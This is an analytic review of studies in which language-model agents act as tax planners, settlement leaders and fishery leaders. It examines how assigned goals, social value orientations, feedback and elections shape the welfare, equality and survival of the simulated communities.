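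A planner can follow this procedure without any preference for equality. If last year's rates scored 0.8 and the rates from three years ago scored 1.0, the obvious move is back towards the older rates, whatever the score measures. If the researchers replaced the welfare formula with total income without changing the prompt's wording, the record of scores would lead the planner towards different taxes. The score therefore provides much of the guidance that a game master would have to get from a stated preference alone.

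A yearly welfare score can guide the planner only if it arrives after the workers have adjusted to its taxes. Karten and colleagues varied the length of the tax year and compared the resulting welfare with a reference optimum.

| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Approximate number of tax years | Welfare as a share of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 38 | 64.9% |
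| 64 | 2,000 | 31 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 23 | 90.0% |

The total number of steps also rises down the table, but the planner probably didn't do better because it had more chances to revise its taxes. Dividing the total by the length of a year gives about 39 chances with 8-step years, when the planner reached 62%, and only about 23 with 256-step years, when it reached 90%. Better information about each tax system more than made up for trying fewer of them. The workers also had far more time in the longer runs, so the table can't fully separate the effect of their accumulated experience from that of the length of a year.

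Another measurement supports the explanation that workers need time to adjust. Immediately after a tax change, workers' average utility rose by more than 2,000 units per step as they found better working hours, and these increases took about 120 steps to die down. A planner scored after 8 steps gets a score based on how workers fare before they have adjusted, much like the planner in the builder's town that expected 94 and got 40.

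It is unclear how many steps a game master's society needs to respond to a tax, because that depends on the model, the agents' memory and how much they can do in one turn. Dizaji's ten episodes may or may not have been enough for six agents. A simulation that stops too early could make a stated preference look powerless because the agents have not yet reacted to it. It could also make a preference look successful if a tax redistributes money first and reduces output later.

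Karten and colleagues also removed sentences from the planner's prompt. One encouraged it to explore different tax rates, and another told it to settle on the rates that had produced the highest score.

| Prompt | Welfare as a share of the reference |
|---|---|
| Both sentences | 84.9% |
| Without the sentence about exploring | 77.9% |
| Without the sentence about settling on the best rates | 63.0% |

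The goal was the same in all three versions, but removing a sentence about how to search lowered the result by up to 22 points, roughly as much as cutting the tax year from 64 steps to 8. This makes it harder to attribute an outcome to the planner's values. If a game master given an equality goal also receives clearer instructions on using its past results, those instructions could account for the more equal town. The paper reports one percentage for each version and each length of year, with no spread across repeated runs, so small differences deserve little weight, though the fall to 63% is large enough to take more seriously.

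Changing the model also helped. The simulation reached 90% of maximum welfare with Llama, 97.8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 98.2% with GPT-4o. Karten and colleagues seem to have replaced the model for the whole simulation, so the gain may come from better planning, workers finding their best hours more reliably, or both. These models are all old now. A current one would probably need fewer tax years to find good rates, but it would still need a score that reflected settled behaviour.

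Keeping the task fixed and changing only the figures the model sees isolates the effect of feedback more cleanly. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) does this with a language model that writes programs to play cooperation games. The model sees either the average reward alone or the reward together with measures such as efficiency and equality. The same design could test whether showing a tax planner an equality figure changes its policy even when its instructions never mention equality.

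### What 90 percent of the optimum means

Karten and colleagues derived the reference optimum, which the planner nearly reached, from the planner's own answer, so it is not an independent benchmark. With seven tax brackets, they searched a grid of variations on the planner's final rates and kept whichever produced the most welfare. With three brackets, they changed the rates slightly, estimated how strongly workers' incomes responded, and put that elasticity into Saez's formula. Both methods could have missed a very different tax system with much higher welfare.

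An exact optimum cannot feasibly be computed at this scale. *Simulating Tax Policy* (Kleiner, 2025), an undergraduate thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, computed one for a society of two workers by going through the possible combinations of tax rates and working hours. With b brackets and n workers there are 11^(b+n) combinations, which is about 161,000 for three brackets and two workers but a number with more than 100 digits for three brackets and 100 workers. The language model converged to the exact solution in the two-worker case, which is a useful check on the method but provides little evidence about the seven-bracket society.

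The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. In the seven-bracket society, the planner's taxes produced 93% more welfare than the US federal schedule, and the reference taxes produced 114% more. Measured from zero, the planner reached 90% of the reference's welfare (193/214), but the federal schedule alone would have reached 47%. Measured from the federal schedule, the planner achieved 82% of the possible improvement (93/114). If the shortest tax years were scored against the same reference, their 62.3% amounts to only about 29% of the possible improvement, which would mean that adjustment time matters more than the original percentages suggest.

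With three brackets, the planner fell further short of the reference. Karten and colleagues put the shortfall across the two settings at 10% to 35%. The three-bracket planner set lower rates than the reference in every bracket, which kept people working but redistributed less. A single welfare score doesn't show this difference, because two planners could both reach 85% of the optimum, one by taxing too little and the other by taxing too much, and produce quite different societies.

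It is also uncertain how much of the 93% gain came from redistribution. Workers in the seven-bracket society lose utility if they are dissatisfied with their taxes, and the researchers set the penalty so that taxes one bracket out of line with a worker's wishes would halve that worker's utility. If every worker went from dissatisfied to satisfied, with the same hours and income as before, welfare would double without any redistribution. The real runs were not that extreme, but for one worker whom Karten and colleagues follow in detail, the planner's final taxes removed almost the whole penalty. A planner could therefore do well on this score partly by giving people the tax rates their biographies favour.

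In another variant, workers elected the planner every year. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly elected each other, and the third worker's utility stayed about 25% below theirs, even though the welfare formula had not changed. This suggests that a planner's official goal competes with the other incentives in the simulation. But because the election changed both who held the office and whom they had to please, this variant can't show what a different stated goal would have done.

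### A planner with two different goals

Neither *TaxAgent* nor *LLM Economist* tested a planner with the opposite goal, so we can't tell how much of their results came from the stated goal rather than from the feedback, the planner's default preference, the search advice or an economy in which welfare was easy to improve.

*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tests one planner with two different goals. Its simulated economy follows the United States from 2014 to 2025. The households are statistical models fitted to a survey of American consumers, not language models, so the wording of the planner's goal cannot directly affect their behaviour. The planner, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model from October 2026, sets the level of income tax and how steeply it rises with income. In one condition its goal is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces,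 and in another it is social welfare.

Under each goal, the model decided on taxes directly in some runs. In others, it first proposed several policies, ran them through a simulation of the economy and picked one based on the results. For each goal, the table shows how access to the simulation changed the outcome compared with deciding directly, in runs without an economic shock.

| Goal | Taxes, compared with deciding directly | Hours worked | GDP | Welfare |
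|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | Generally lower and less progressive | +13.3% | +8.9% | Not reported |
| Social welfare | Higher and more progressive | −12.4% | −11.1% | +34.4% |

The figures for the GDP goal are averages over five pairs of runs with matching random seeds. The same model cut taxes for one goal and raised them for the other, so hours and GDP moved in opposite directions under the two goals. This is what one would expect if a planner's goal steers a society through its taxpayers.

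Mi and colleagues compare planning methods within each goal, not the goals with each other, but their results allow part of that comparison. The simulation-guided planner ended with GDP 8.9% above the direct planner's under the GDP goal and 11.1% below it under the welfare goal. It could have produced equally large economies under both goals only if the direct planner had generated about 22% more GDP when pursuing welfare than when pursuing GDP. That is hard to believe, so changing the goal almost certainly changed the final state of the economy when the planner could test its policies first.

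No such conclusion follows for the planner that decided directly, because the figures in the table are consistent with it setting exactly the same taxes under both goals. It also appears to have fallen well short of what it could have achieved. It produced about a quarter less welfare than the simulation-guided planner. In a related task, the model ran the pension system with the goal of building up the pension fund. It set contributions at 9.4% on average when deciding directly and at 17.5% when using the simulation, which left the fund with an 87% larger balance. Higher contributions would have served the goal, so when deciding directly the model either failed to identify how high they could go or limited them for some other reason.

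The simulation also blurs the difference between a goal in words and a goal as a number, because once the planner had forecasts for its candidate policies, it could pick the one with the best result for its goal, as a few lines of ordinary code could. The same model of the economy appears to have produced both the forecasts and the final results, so the planner could test policies on the economy in which it would be judged. A real government can't do this, and neither can a game master whose agents are language models with unpredictable replies, unless its designer lets it run copies of the town ahead of time.

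A game master with a sentence about equality in its prompt is normally in the same position as the direct planner in Mi and colleagues' experiment. The informative comparison would therefore be between the taxes that planner chose when its goal was GDP and those it chose when its goal was welfare. They ran the planner under both goals, so the records for this comparison should already exist.

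## Leaders with an assigned concern for others in the Port of Mars game

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) gave five language-model agents different degrees of concern for others, made one of them leader, and recorded whether their settlement on Mars survived. Unlike a tax planner, who can change what people earn, the leader had only a title and had to rely on talk and example, which the others could ignore. The agents mostly behaved as instructed, but the settlement survived less often when the more generous agents led.

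### A port that needs constant upkeep

Researchers at Arizona State University first built Port of Mars as a card game for studying how groups look after something they share. Each of five players receives ten time-blocks a round. A block spent on upkeep raises the port's health by one. Players use the remaining blocks to buy resources, which they turn into accomplishments that earn points. Health starts at 100 and drops by 25 at the start of each round. If it reaches zero, everyone dies and nobody wins. Otherwise the player with the most points wins.

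In the language-model version, a game lasts nine rounds, though the agents don't know this. Wear lowers the port's health by 225 points over that time, so the five agents together have to restore more than 125, or a little under three blocks each per round. Random events such as dust storms can increase the amount they need to restore. One event occurs per round while health is above 65, two when it is between 35 and 65, and three below that, so a neglected port tends to decline faster. Some accomplishments, known as dirty cards, earn their owner points but lower the port's health.

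Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, plays all five agents. Each round, the agents deal with events, hold a meeting, privately plan their upkeep, buy resources and trade.

### Concern for others as an angle

Social value orientation is the weight that someone gives to other people's rewards relative to their own. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, measure it with six choices about dividing points between oneself and a stranger. They take the average amount kept, $\bar{A}_s$, and the average amount given, $\bar{A}_o$, and turn them into an angle:

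$$\text{SVO} = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{A}_o - 50}{\bar{A}_s - 50}\right)$$

Someone who keeps 81 points on average and gives the other person 68 has an angle of about 30 degrees, whose tangent is 0.58, or 18 divided by 31 after subtracting 50 from each average. Someone who considers only their own payoff has an angle close to 0, and someone who prefers the other person to have less has a negative angle. Murphy and colleagues classify people as competitive below −12.04 degrees, individualistic from there to 22.45, prosocial up to 57.15, and altruistic above that. In their sample of 56 people, about 59% were prosocial and 35% individualistic.

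Slumbers and colleagues gave their five agents angles of −15, 0, 15, 30 and 60 degrees. The lowest and highest are close to the scores of a perfectly consistent competitor (−16.26) and a perfect altruist (61.39) on this test. In each agent's prompt, they wrote that its orientation defined its personality, listed the four categories with their boundaries, and stated its angle. The model could therefore look up its category and play that type without otherwise using the angle. In a sample plan, the agent at −15 degrees first works out that it is competitive. In the same prompt, they told every agent, including the altruist, that its job was to earn more points than the others.

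An assigned angle differs from a game master's stated social preference because it describes how an agent weighs its own rewards against those of others, without reference to equality or total output.

### Individual agents follow their angle

In the games without a leader, the angle clearly affected what the agents did.

| | Agent at −15° | Agent at 60° |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks spent on upkeep per round | about 3 | about 7 |
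| Dirty cards used when available | 60% | 20% |
| Average final points | 10 | 4 |

The agents with low angles also turned down more trades and more often asked for more than they offered. Dirty-card use did not fall steadily from one angle to the next, so the agents complied better in some decisions than in others.

The model's upkeep contributions varied more with its assigned angle than people's do with their measured angle. In *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues (2024) measured the orientation of students before they played an online version of the game. Each extra degree predicted 0.017 more blocks of upkeep per round, after adjusting for factors such as the port's health. At that rate, two people 75 degrees apart would differ by 1.3 blocks, whereas the two agents, which were also 75 degrees apart, differed by about 4.

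Newer models also act on an assigned orientation. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, on the Centipede Game. Two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and keep 75% of a growing pot or pass the decision to the other player. The researchers gave each model a real person's choices in the six-question test, along with the resulting angle and label, and instructed it to act accordingly. Across all eight models together, a higher angle made ending the game less likely at 11 of the 12 decision points. The exception was a last turn on which passing left both players with nothing, so taking the money was the considerate choice.

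This kind of individual compliance doesn't require the model to have a stable orientation of its own. When Saponara and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the six questions without an assigned profile, it scored as self-interested when answering as a participant and prosocial when predicting a participant's answers. Compliance also doesn't make the play realistic. In the version of the game that could end with nothing for either player, only two of the eight models came closer to human behaviour than a coin flip would have.

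In Port of Mars, groups with more concern for others generally did better. Janssen and colleagues found an average angle of 32.6 degrees in human groups that survived and 29.1 in those that didn't. Slumbers and colleagues ran further games in which an agent at −30 degrees replaced the one at 30, and these groups did worse on upkeep, points and equality. The angles don't easily explain why the agents survived more often than the students. The original five agents average only 18 degrees but survived 81% of their games, while the student groups survived 15 of 41. The model may tend to cooperate whatever angle it is given. The agents also met every round, but that can explain only part of the gap, because they still survived 71% of games without meetings.

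### Giving one agent the title

The leadership experiment used the same five angles in every game and changed which agent held the title of leader, so the group's total concern for others stayed the same. Slumbers and colleagues also varied who knew about the leader.

The paper reports the percentage of games that each agent won for each leader. Nobody wins when the port collapses, so these percentages add up to the survival rate if every game in which the port survives has one winner. The totals across all five leaders were 414, 336 and 334 out of a possible 500.

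| Who knows which agent is the leader | Sum over five leaders | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 414 | 83% |
| Everyone except the leader | 336 | 67% |
| Only the leader, who may tell the others | 334 | 67% |
| No leader (earlier games) | – | 81% |

Compared with the games without a leader, an openly announced leader made almost no difference, and a leader known to only some of the agents seems to have done harm. Slumbers and colleagues take the first row as a sign that a recognised leader helps a group sustain a shared resource, but this comparison supports a more modest conclusion.

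In all three variants, survival fell as the leader's angle rose, and it was lowest under the leaders at 30 and 60 degrees. (In a simulated fishery, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, found the opposite pattern.)

How reliable these differences are depends on the number of games. The paper reports 50 per variant, which would be ten for each leader. But in one variant the agent at −15 degrees won 18% of the games it led, which is impossible with ten games and fits 9 out of 50. The three sums would also be multiples of ten if each leader had ten games, and they are not. It seems more likely that each leader had 50 games in each variant. The 16-point gap between the announced leaders and the others would then be about four times the typical chance variation. With 50 games per variant, the gap would be less than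 twice the typical chance variation, and the survival rate of any single leader would be very uncertain.

### Persuasion, or no room to give more

Slumbers and colleagues suggest that selfish leaders persuade the others to contribute to upkeep while saving their own blocks. This is plausible because a leader who persuades each of the other four to contribute one more block gains the port four blocks a round. The agent at 60 degrees already contributes about seven, so it could add only three more by giving up everything it has left.

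Their evidence is that what the leader at −15 degrees says differs from what it plans. In one meeting it tells the others that "the Port's health comes first", but in its private plan for the round it writes "I prioritize my own goals this round" and sets aside a minimal amount for upkeep. Research on people gives the idea some support. Cartwright, Chai and Xue (2025), in *Leadership in a social dilemma*, found that leaders who said they were prosocial made groups more efficient even when followers could not fully trust the claim. But cooperation was highest when the leader really was prosocial and the followers knew it.

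The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. A single call to the model writes every agent's lines in the meeting and sees all five angles, so no agent composes its own appeal or decides how to answer another's. Another call summarises the meeting for each agent, and a further call writes the private plan. The leader's words and plan could therefore differ because the model wrote them in response to different prompts. The planning prompt also includes a sample answer that mentions "an opportunity to focus on acquiring resources" and proposes contributing minimally, and one of the leader's two quoted plans repeats it almost word for word.

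Two of the study's results also count against deliberate persuasion. First, survival declined even when the leader did not know it was the leader and so had no role to exploit. Second, when only the leader knew of its role, four of the five leaders won much less often than usual, whereas a leader that gets others to contribute while keeping its own blocks should win more often.

The other explanation from Slumbers and colleagues is that generous leaders already contribute close to their maximum, so the title can't make them do much more. This could explain why a generous leader fails to improve on a group without one, but not why the group does worse. In the two variants that averaged 67% survival, groups under the leaders at 30 and 60 degrees survived less often than that average, compared with 81% for groups with no leader. The explanation also accounts for a downward trend only if selfish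 leaders start giving more once they have the title, and the quoted plans show one selfish leader giving as little as it can.

Human experiments don't suggest that prosocial leaders generally lack room to improve their group's results. In the laboratory groups of *The Dynamics of Prosocial Leadership*, prosocial leaders increased their contributions after taking charge, while selfish ones reduced theirs. Followers responded to what their leader gave, and groups with prosocial leaders produced substantially more. But those leaders could punish members who gave too little, and a leader in Port of Mars cannot. Slumbers and colleagues cite *Self-benefiting in the allocation of scarce resources* (van Dijk and de Cremer, 2006), which found that selfish leaders allocate more to themselves than prosocial ones do. That finding is consistent with the private plans but doesn't explain why the port would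 survive.

### Records that would separate the explanations

Survival rates and lists of winners can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both are about who contributed to upkeep. The explanations make different predictions about each agent's contributions and about games in which nobody can talk.

| Comparison | If selfish leaders persuade others | If generous leaders have no room |
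|---|---|---|
| Upkeep paid by the −15° agent as leader, compared with no leader | Same or lower | Higher |
| Upkeep paid by the other four under that leader, compared with no leader | Higher | About the same |
| Survival with a leader but no meetings | No longer depends on the leader's angle | Still falls as the angle rises |

The first two comparisons need only the spending records of games that Slumbers and colleagues have already run. The third needs new games, because the researchers removed the meetings only from groups without a leader. A more direct test of persuasion would give a generous leader the speeches of a selfish one without changing the generous leader's spending. The test would be fair only if each agent wrote its own lines.

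The records might also show that neither explanation is right. If the other four invested less under the leader at 60 degrees, they probably relaxed because someone generous was in charge. People do something similar when the port itself looks safe. Janssen and colleagues found that players invested most when the port's health was around 50 and less when it was higher.

The reversal cannot be carried over to a game master, because the leader is also a player. It has blocks to save and points to win, so it can gain by urging others to contribute to upkeep. A game master owns nothing in the town, so an angle that weighs its own rewards against other people's would have no clear meaning for it. The game master also decides what happens, whereas the leader's title gives it no control over upkeep, trades or events.

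The language-model call that writes the meetings is the part of this simulation that most resembles a game master. It receives every agent's angle and writes what all of them say, and summaries of its text shape their plans. A researcher could add a sentence about equality to that call's prompt, leave the five agents and the rules unchanged, and compare upkeep, survival and final points with games without the sentence.

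## Elected and appointed leaders sharing a fishery

The leader in Port of Mars had a title but could only talk. In Faulkner and colleagues' simulated fishing communities, the leader writes a policy that every agent reads before deciding how much to catch. These communities did much better under leaders who cared about others, the reverse of the Port of Mars result. The study includes 640 simulations, ten for each setting, so readers can also estimate how often a single run would be misleading.

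The community is an extension of GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In GovSim, five language-model agents share a resource that regrows every month, such as the fish in a lake, and each privately decides how much to take. Most of the models they tested destroyed the resource, and the best, GPT-4o, sustained it for all twelve months in only 53% of runs.

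### One cycle on the lake

In the version with leaders, eight or twenty agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. A simulation lasts six monthly cycles, or ends early if fewer than 5 tons remain. A cycle has five phases:

1. Policy: each leader or candidate writes an agenda with principles for sustainable fishing, a way of allocating quotas and an approach to enforcement.
2. Election: the voters read the agendas in random order, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Groups with an appointed leader skip this phase.
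3. Harvest: every agent, including the leader, privately chooses a catch. The leader's agenda is in the prompt, but nothing enforces it. The program then multiplies the remaining fish by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to the limit of 100 tons.
4. Discussion: the leader receives the true catches, writes a report on them and opens a group conversation.
5. Reflection: each agent stores lessons in its memory, which feeds its later prompts.

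When the lake is full and the fish double, the group can take 50 tons without shrinking the stock. That is 6.25 tons each for eight agents and 2.5 tons each for twenty.

The leader's prompt states that a social value orientation (the angle used in Port of Mars) will define the leader's personality and actions. It describes four types, names the leader's type, and gives an angle drawn at random from that type's range. In these descriptions, an altruistic person makes sacrifices for others, whereas a prosocial one wants everyone to do well or seeks "fairness and equality in outcomes". The prosocial leader's prompt therefore comes close to a stated social preference.

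The ordinary voters have no orientation. All agents, including the altruists, are supposed to maximise their own long-run income. Faulkner and colleagues use two versions of the prompt, each in half the runs. In the version they call truthful, agents are told to be honest and explain their reasoning. In the one they call deceptive, agents may conceal or manipulate information.

### What an appointed leader changes

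An appointed leader holds the post for the whole simulation and is the only agent in its group with an orientation, so comparing these groups isolates the effect of changing the leader's orientation. The table shows the results for eight GPT-4o agents with the truthful prompt.

| Leader | Total catch (tons) | Runs that survived | Equality | Leader's catch per cycle | Catch per cycle of each other agent |
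|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 220.6 | 9 of 10 | 0.97 | 4.9 | about 4.7 |
| Altruistic | 181.9 | 8 of 10 | 0.90 | 3.0 | about 4.6 |
| Individualistic | 165.1 | 4 of 10 | 0.76 | 9.1 | about 6.1 |
| Competitive | 101.2 | 0 of 10 | 0.78 | 34.7 | about 8.2 |
| None | 118.1 | 0 of 10 | 0.76 | – | about 7.8 |

Faulkner and colleagues call the total catch "social welfare", but it is a measure of productivity and ignores who gets the fish. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, as in GovSim, without the stretching that Zheng and colleagues applied. (The paper's text at times labels these equality scores "Gini Index", which would reverse their meaning.)

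The last column, a rough calculation from the other averages, separates the leader's own restraint from its influence on everyone else. The neutral agents took about 8 tons each per cycle without a leader or under a competitive one, but less than 5 under a prosocial or altruistic leader. They had no assigned concern for others and were free to ignore the agenda, so the leader's words and example probably changed their behaviour and, through it, the outcome.

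The leader's values may have mattered less than a catch figure in its agenda. In the sample agendas, prosocial and altruistic leaders give a total catch of 40 tons, or 5 tons each, as an example of a fair quota. In one prosocial group, a five-ton limit then appears in the agents' memories month after month. In the sample agenda by a competitive leader, the leader promises itself a larger share and gives no figure.

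The runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, fit this explanation. Without a leader, these agents fished too cautiously and caught only about 2.4 tons each per cycle. Under a prosocial leader, they caught about 4.7. A prosocial leader reduced the catch of GPT-4o agents, so both groups ended up close to 5 tons per agent per cycle.

Even without a leader, agents sustained the resource for significantly longer when Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to the prompts giving the largest catch per agent that the resource could withstand if everyone took that much. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, where the smaller models failed without the sentence. So a preference for equality might improve a society mainly by leading the game master to announce a workable quota. A researcher could test this by putting the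 same five-ton quota in the competitive leader's agenda and measuring how much of the gap remained.

### Why the most generous leader is not the best

The altruistic leader took less fish than the prosocial one, but its group also caught less in total. Leaving fish in the lake helps others only when the stock has room to grow. If the lake is already full and the altruist gives up three tons that nobody else catches, much of that sacrifice benefits no one.

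GPT-4.1 gives an extreme example. With eight agents and the deceptive prompt, all ten groups under an altruistic leader survived the six cycles, but they caught only 102.9 tons per group, or about 17 tons per cycle, when a full lake could supply 50. Groups under a competitive leader caught 100 tons by emptying the lake in the first month. The altruistic leader took less than one ton per cycle, so it clearly followed its orientation. It also kept the lake from collapsing, but the community gained almost nothing from the extra five months.

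Among the GPT-4o groups, those with prosocial leaders caught 39 tons more than those with altruistic leaders. Roughly 22 of those tons came from the prosocial groups' lakes lasting longer, which is weak evidence because only one more altruistic group than prosocial group collapsed. The other 17 tons came from the altruistic groups catching less per cycle, mostly because their leaders took less.

The ranking was also inconsistent across models and prompts. Groups with altruistic leaders caught more than those with prosocial leaders in three of the eight combinations of model, group size and prompt. Averaged over all eight, groups with prosocial leaders caught 17 tons more, with a standard error of about 9. Prosocial leaders probably lead to larger catches, but the evidence is much weaker than it appears from the GPT-4o figures alone.

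### Equal shares of an empty lake

The results for groups of twenty GPT-4.1 agents with the truthful prompt show that an equality score can be misleading on its own.

| Group | Total catch (tons) | Runs that survived | Equality | Equality × total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 100.0 | 0 of 10 | 0.85 | 85 |
| Appointed altruistic leader | 136.6 | 7 of 10 | 0.87 | 119 |
| Appointed prosocial leader | 172.9 | 10 of 10 | 0.95 | 164 |
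| Elected leader, one candidate of each type | 159.9 | 9 of 10 | 0.61 | 98 |

Every group without a leader emptied the lake in the first month. The agents caught about 5 tons each, twice the sustainable amount. Their catches were fairly equal because differences could arise in only one harvest.

The groups with elected leaders, in the last row, score much lower on the equality index, but an ordinary voter in them ended up with about 6 tons, and the lake usually still had fish. Much of the inequality came from two candidates, a competitive one who took roughly 38 tons over the simulation and an altruistic one who chose to take about 2. A game master that pursued the equality index alone would favor the leaderless groups, in which everyone soon runs out of fish.

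### What elections add and what they cost

Groups that hold elections have four candidates with assigned orientations, and the remaining agents vote. A Balanced group has one altruistic, one prosocial, one individualistic and one competitive candidate. In a Lean Altruistic group, a second prosocial candidate replaces the competitive one. In a Lean Competitive group, a second individualistic candidate replaces the altruistic one.

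Voters strongly preferred the altruistic and prosocial candidates, and competitive ones frequently got no votes. The choice was often easy. For example, one individualistic candidate's agenda listed "Maximize Personal Gain" as its leading principle and promised to create divisions among the other fishermen. Even when selfish candidates were allowed to deceive, their sample agendas openly put their own income first. The elections are therefore little evidence that voters could spot a selfish candidate who hid its aims. Under the deceptive prompt, however, individualistic candidates won a competitive share of the vote in some of the Gemini groups.

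The next table averages the results over all eight combinations of model, group size and prompt.

| Leader | Runs | Survived | Total catch (tons) | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed, prosocial | 80 | 86% | 188 | 0.92 |
| Appointed, altruistic | 80 | 84% | 170 | 0.88 |
| Elected | 240 | 70% | 172 | 0.74 |
| Appointed, individualistic | 80 | 30% | 141 | 0.81 |
| None | 80 | 29% | 120 | 0.78 |
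| Appointed, competitive | 80 | 1% | 101 | 0.78 |

Groups with elected leaders caught about 43% more fish than groups without a leader and survived 58% longer. Faulkner and colleagues report larger gains, 55.4% and 128.6%, but those figures do not match the averages in their tables.

They also report that elected leaders outperform appointed ones, averaging 172 tons against about 150. But a quarter of the appointed leaders were competitive, and their fisheries almost always collapsed. Without them, the appointed average rises to 166 and most of the advantage disappears. An election protects a group from a terrible leader, which helps when nobody knows the candidates' orientations in advance. Someone who already knew which candidate was prosocial would do better to appoint that candidate.

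Groups with elections also had the lowest average equality in the table. With GPT-4o and the truthful prompt, they scored 0.79, compared with 0.97 under an appointed prosocial leader. This was probably because the losing candidates stay in the community and keep fishing, not because of voting itself. In the Balanced GPT-4o groups, the competitive candidate took about 11.5 tons per cycle, a quarter of the total catch. The Lean Altruistic groups, which have no competitive candidate, scored 0.91. A group with the same members might have been just as unequal under an appointed leader, but Faulkner and colleagues did not test this.

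More generous candidates did not always help either. With eight GPT-4.1 agents and the truthful prompt, the Lean Altruistic groups all survived but caught an average of 122 tons. The Lean Competitive groups averaged 218 tons, even though their fishery collapsed in four of ten runs. The generous agents fished so cautiously that their communities would have gained from including someone greedier.

### When the group's decisions bind

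An elected leader controls the agenda but not anyone's catch. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) changed this by letting five agents write laws as short computer programs, vote on them, and live under the ones that passed. The laws could limit catches, move wealth between agents or expel a member. Each agent needed 7 tons a round to stay in the community. Rehm used eight models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are newer than those in the study of elections.

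When fish were plentiful, the share of communities that finished without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75.0% with them, but this increase could easily be chance (p = 0.21 after correcting for the number of comparisons). When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed all five agents, the share was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. Allowing one agent to pass laws without a majority raised it to 15.0%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The power to bind others did not reliably save a community, so a game master's rulings, which are always binding, can't be relied on to do so either.

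Rehm also tested the effect of adding a single sentence about values to the prompt. The models voted on a fixed law that would expel the voter, with 80 ballots per condition. When the lake could not feed everyone, 34% accepted their own expulsion with no added sentence. A reminder of their duty to the community raised this to 91%, and an instruction to follow their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. When fish were plentiful and expulsion would have saved nobody, the approval rates differed by no more than 9 points. The same stated preference can therefore have a large effect on a model's decisions in one situation and little in another. The votes were isolated, so the experiment measured compliance and did not test what would happen to a community whose members all had the sentence in their prompts.

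### Why Port of Mars came out the other way

Slumbers and colleagues found that the settlement on Mars survived less often as its leader's concern for others increased. In the fishery, groups survived about 85% of the time under prosocial and altruistic leaders, 30% under individualistic leaders and 1% under competitive leaders. Both studies recorded survival, so a difference in what they measured can't explain why their results conflict.

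The fishery includes more extreme leaders than Port of Mars. Its competitive leaders have angles between −12 and −45 degrees, while the most selfish agent in Port of Mars has an angle of −15. But the individualistic leaders, whose range includes the angles of two Port of Mars agents (0 and 15 degrees), also caught less than the prosocial leaders in all eight combinations, so the order remains the same without the extreme cases.

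The choice of model explains little more. Port of Mars used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the closest model in the fishery runs is Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the truthful prompt, the newer model's groups caught almost the same amount under individualistic and prosocial leaders (222 and 224 tons). With the deceptive prompt, they caught 133 tons under individualistic leaders and 211 under prosocial ones. An older model might behave differently, but these runs give no sign that Gemini groups do better under individualistic leaders.

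The rules of the two games matter more. An agent in the fishery can ask for all the fish in the lake, and competitive leaders asked for between 23 and 65 tons on average. If a leader takes 35 tons and seven others take 5 each, the remaining 30 tons double to 60, which is too little for another month of the same catches. In Port of Mars, a selfish player can at worst contribute nothing to upkeep, and the other four can still offset the ordinary wear of 25 points a round by contributing a little over six of their ten blocks each. This difference helps explain why competitive leaders were so disastrous in the fishery, but not why prosocial leaders did much better than no leader.

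The written agendas probably account for that. Leaders in Port of Mars had no formal policy for setting a quota, and groups with an openly announced leader survived about as often as groups without one. Selfish leaders also talked differently in the two games. Faulkner and colleagues used a language model to classify the GPT-4o leaders' statements. It labeled 71% of the prosocial leaders' statements cooperative, but only 36% of the competitive leaders', whether or not the competitive leaders were allowed to deceive. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that selfish leaders in Port of Mars succeeded by urging others to contribute. If so, selfish leaders in the fishery used that method much less.

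The most important difference may be who belongs to the group. Port of Mars kept the same five agents and moved the leader's title among them, so the altruist contributed to upkeep whether or not it led. In the fishery, replacing an altruistic leader with a competitive one removes a generous member and adds a greedy one, who can do serious damage even without a title. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer who cared only about its own profit to established GPT-4o groups, the survival rate was 33% and equality was 0.72, compared with 53% and 0.94 in the original groups. Slumbers and colleagues likewise found that their groups did worse when a more selfish agent replaced a prosocial one.

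The two results are compatible because a community can benefit from having a generous member but gain nothing from making that member its leader. The neutral agents' smaller catches show that a generous leader in the fishery influenced others, but it might have had the same influence without the title. Curvo and colleagues found that, in mixed groups without leaders, agents running on a stronger model could influence those on a weaker one to behave more sustainably.

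None of this explains why survival in Port of Mars fell under generous leaders instead of staying the same. A researcher could separate the effect of leadership from that of membership by keeping all four candidates in the Balanced fishing group and appointing each in turn. If survival still depended on who led, that would show that leadership has an effect apart from membership.

### How often a single run would mislead

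The fishery also shows the risk of running each condition only once, as Dizaji did. In eight-agent GPT-4o simulations with the truthful prompt, the average catch over ten runs was 220.6 ± 9.5 tons under a prosocial leader and 181.9 ± 18.5 tons under an altruistic one. A researcher who ran each condition once could find the opposite order. How often that would happen is unclear because Faulkner and colleagues do not appear to define the plus-or-minus figures.

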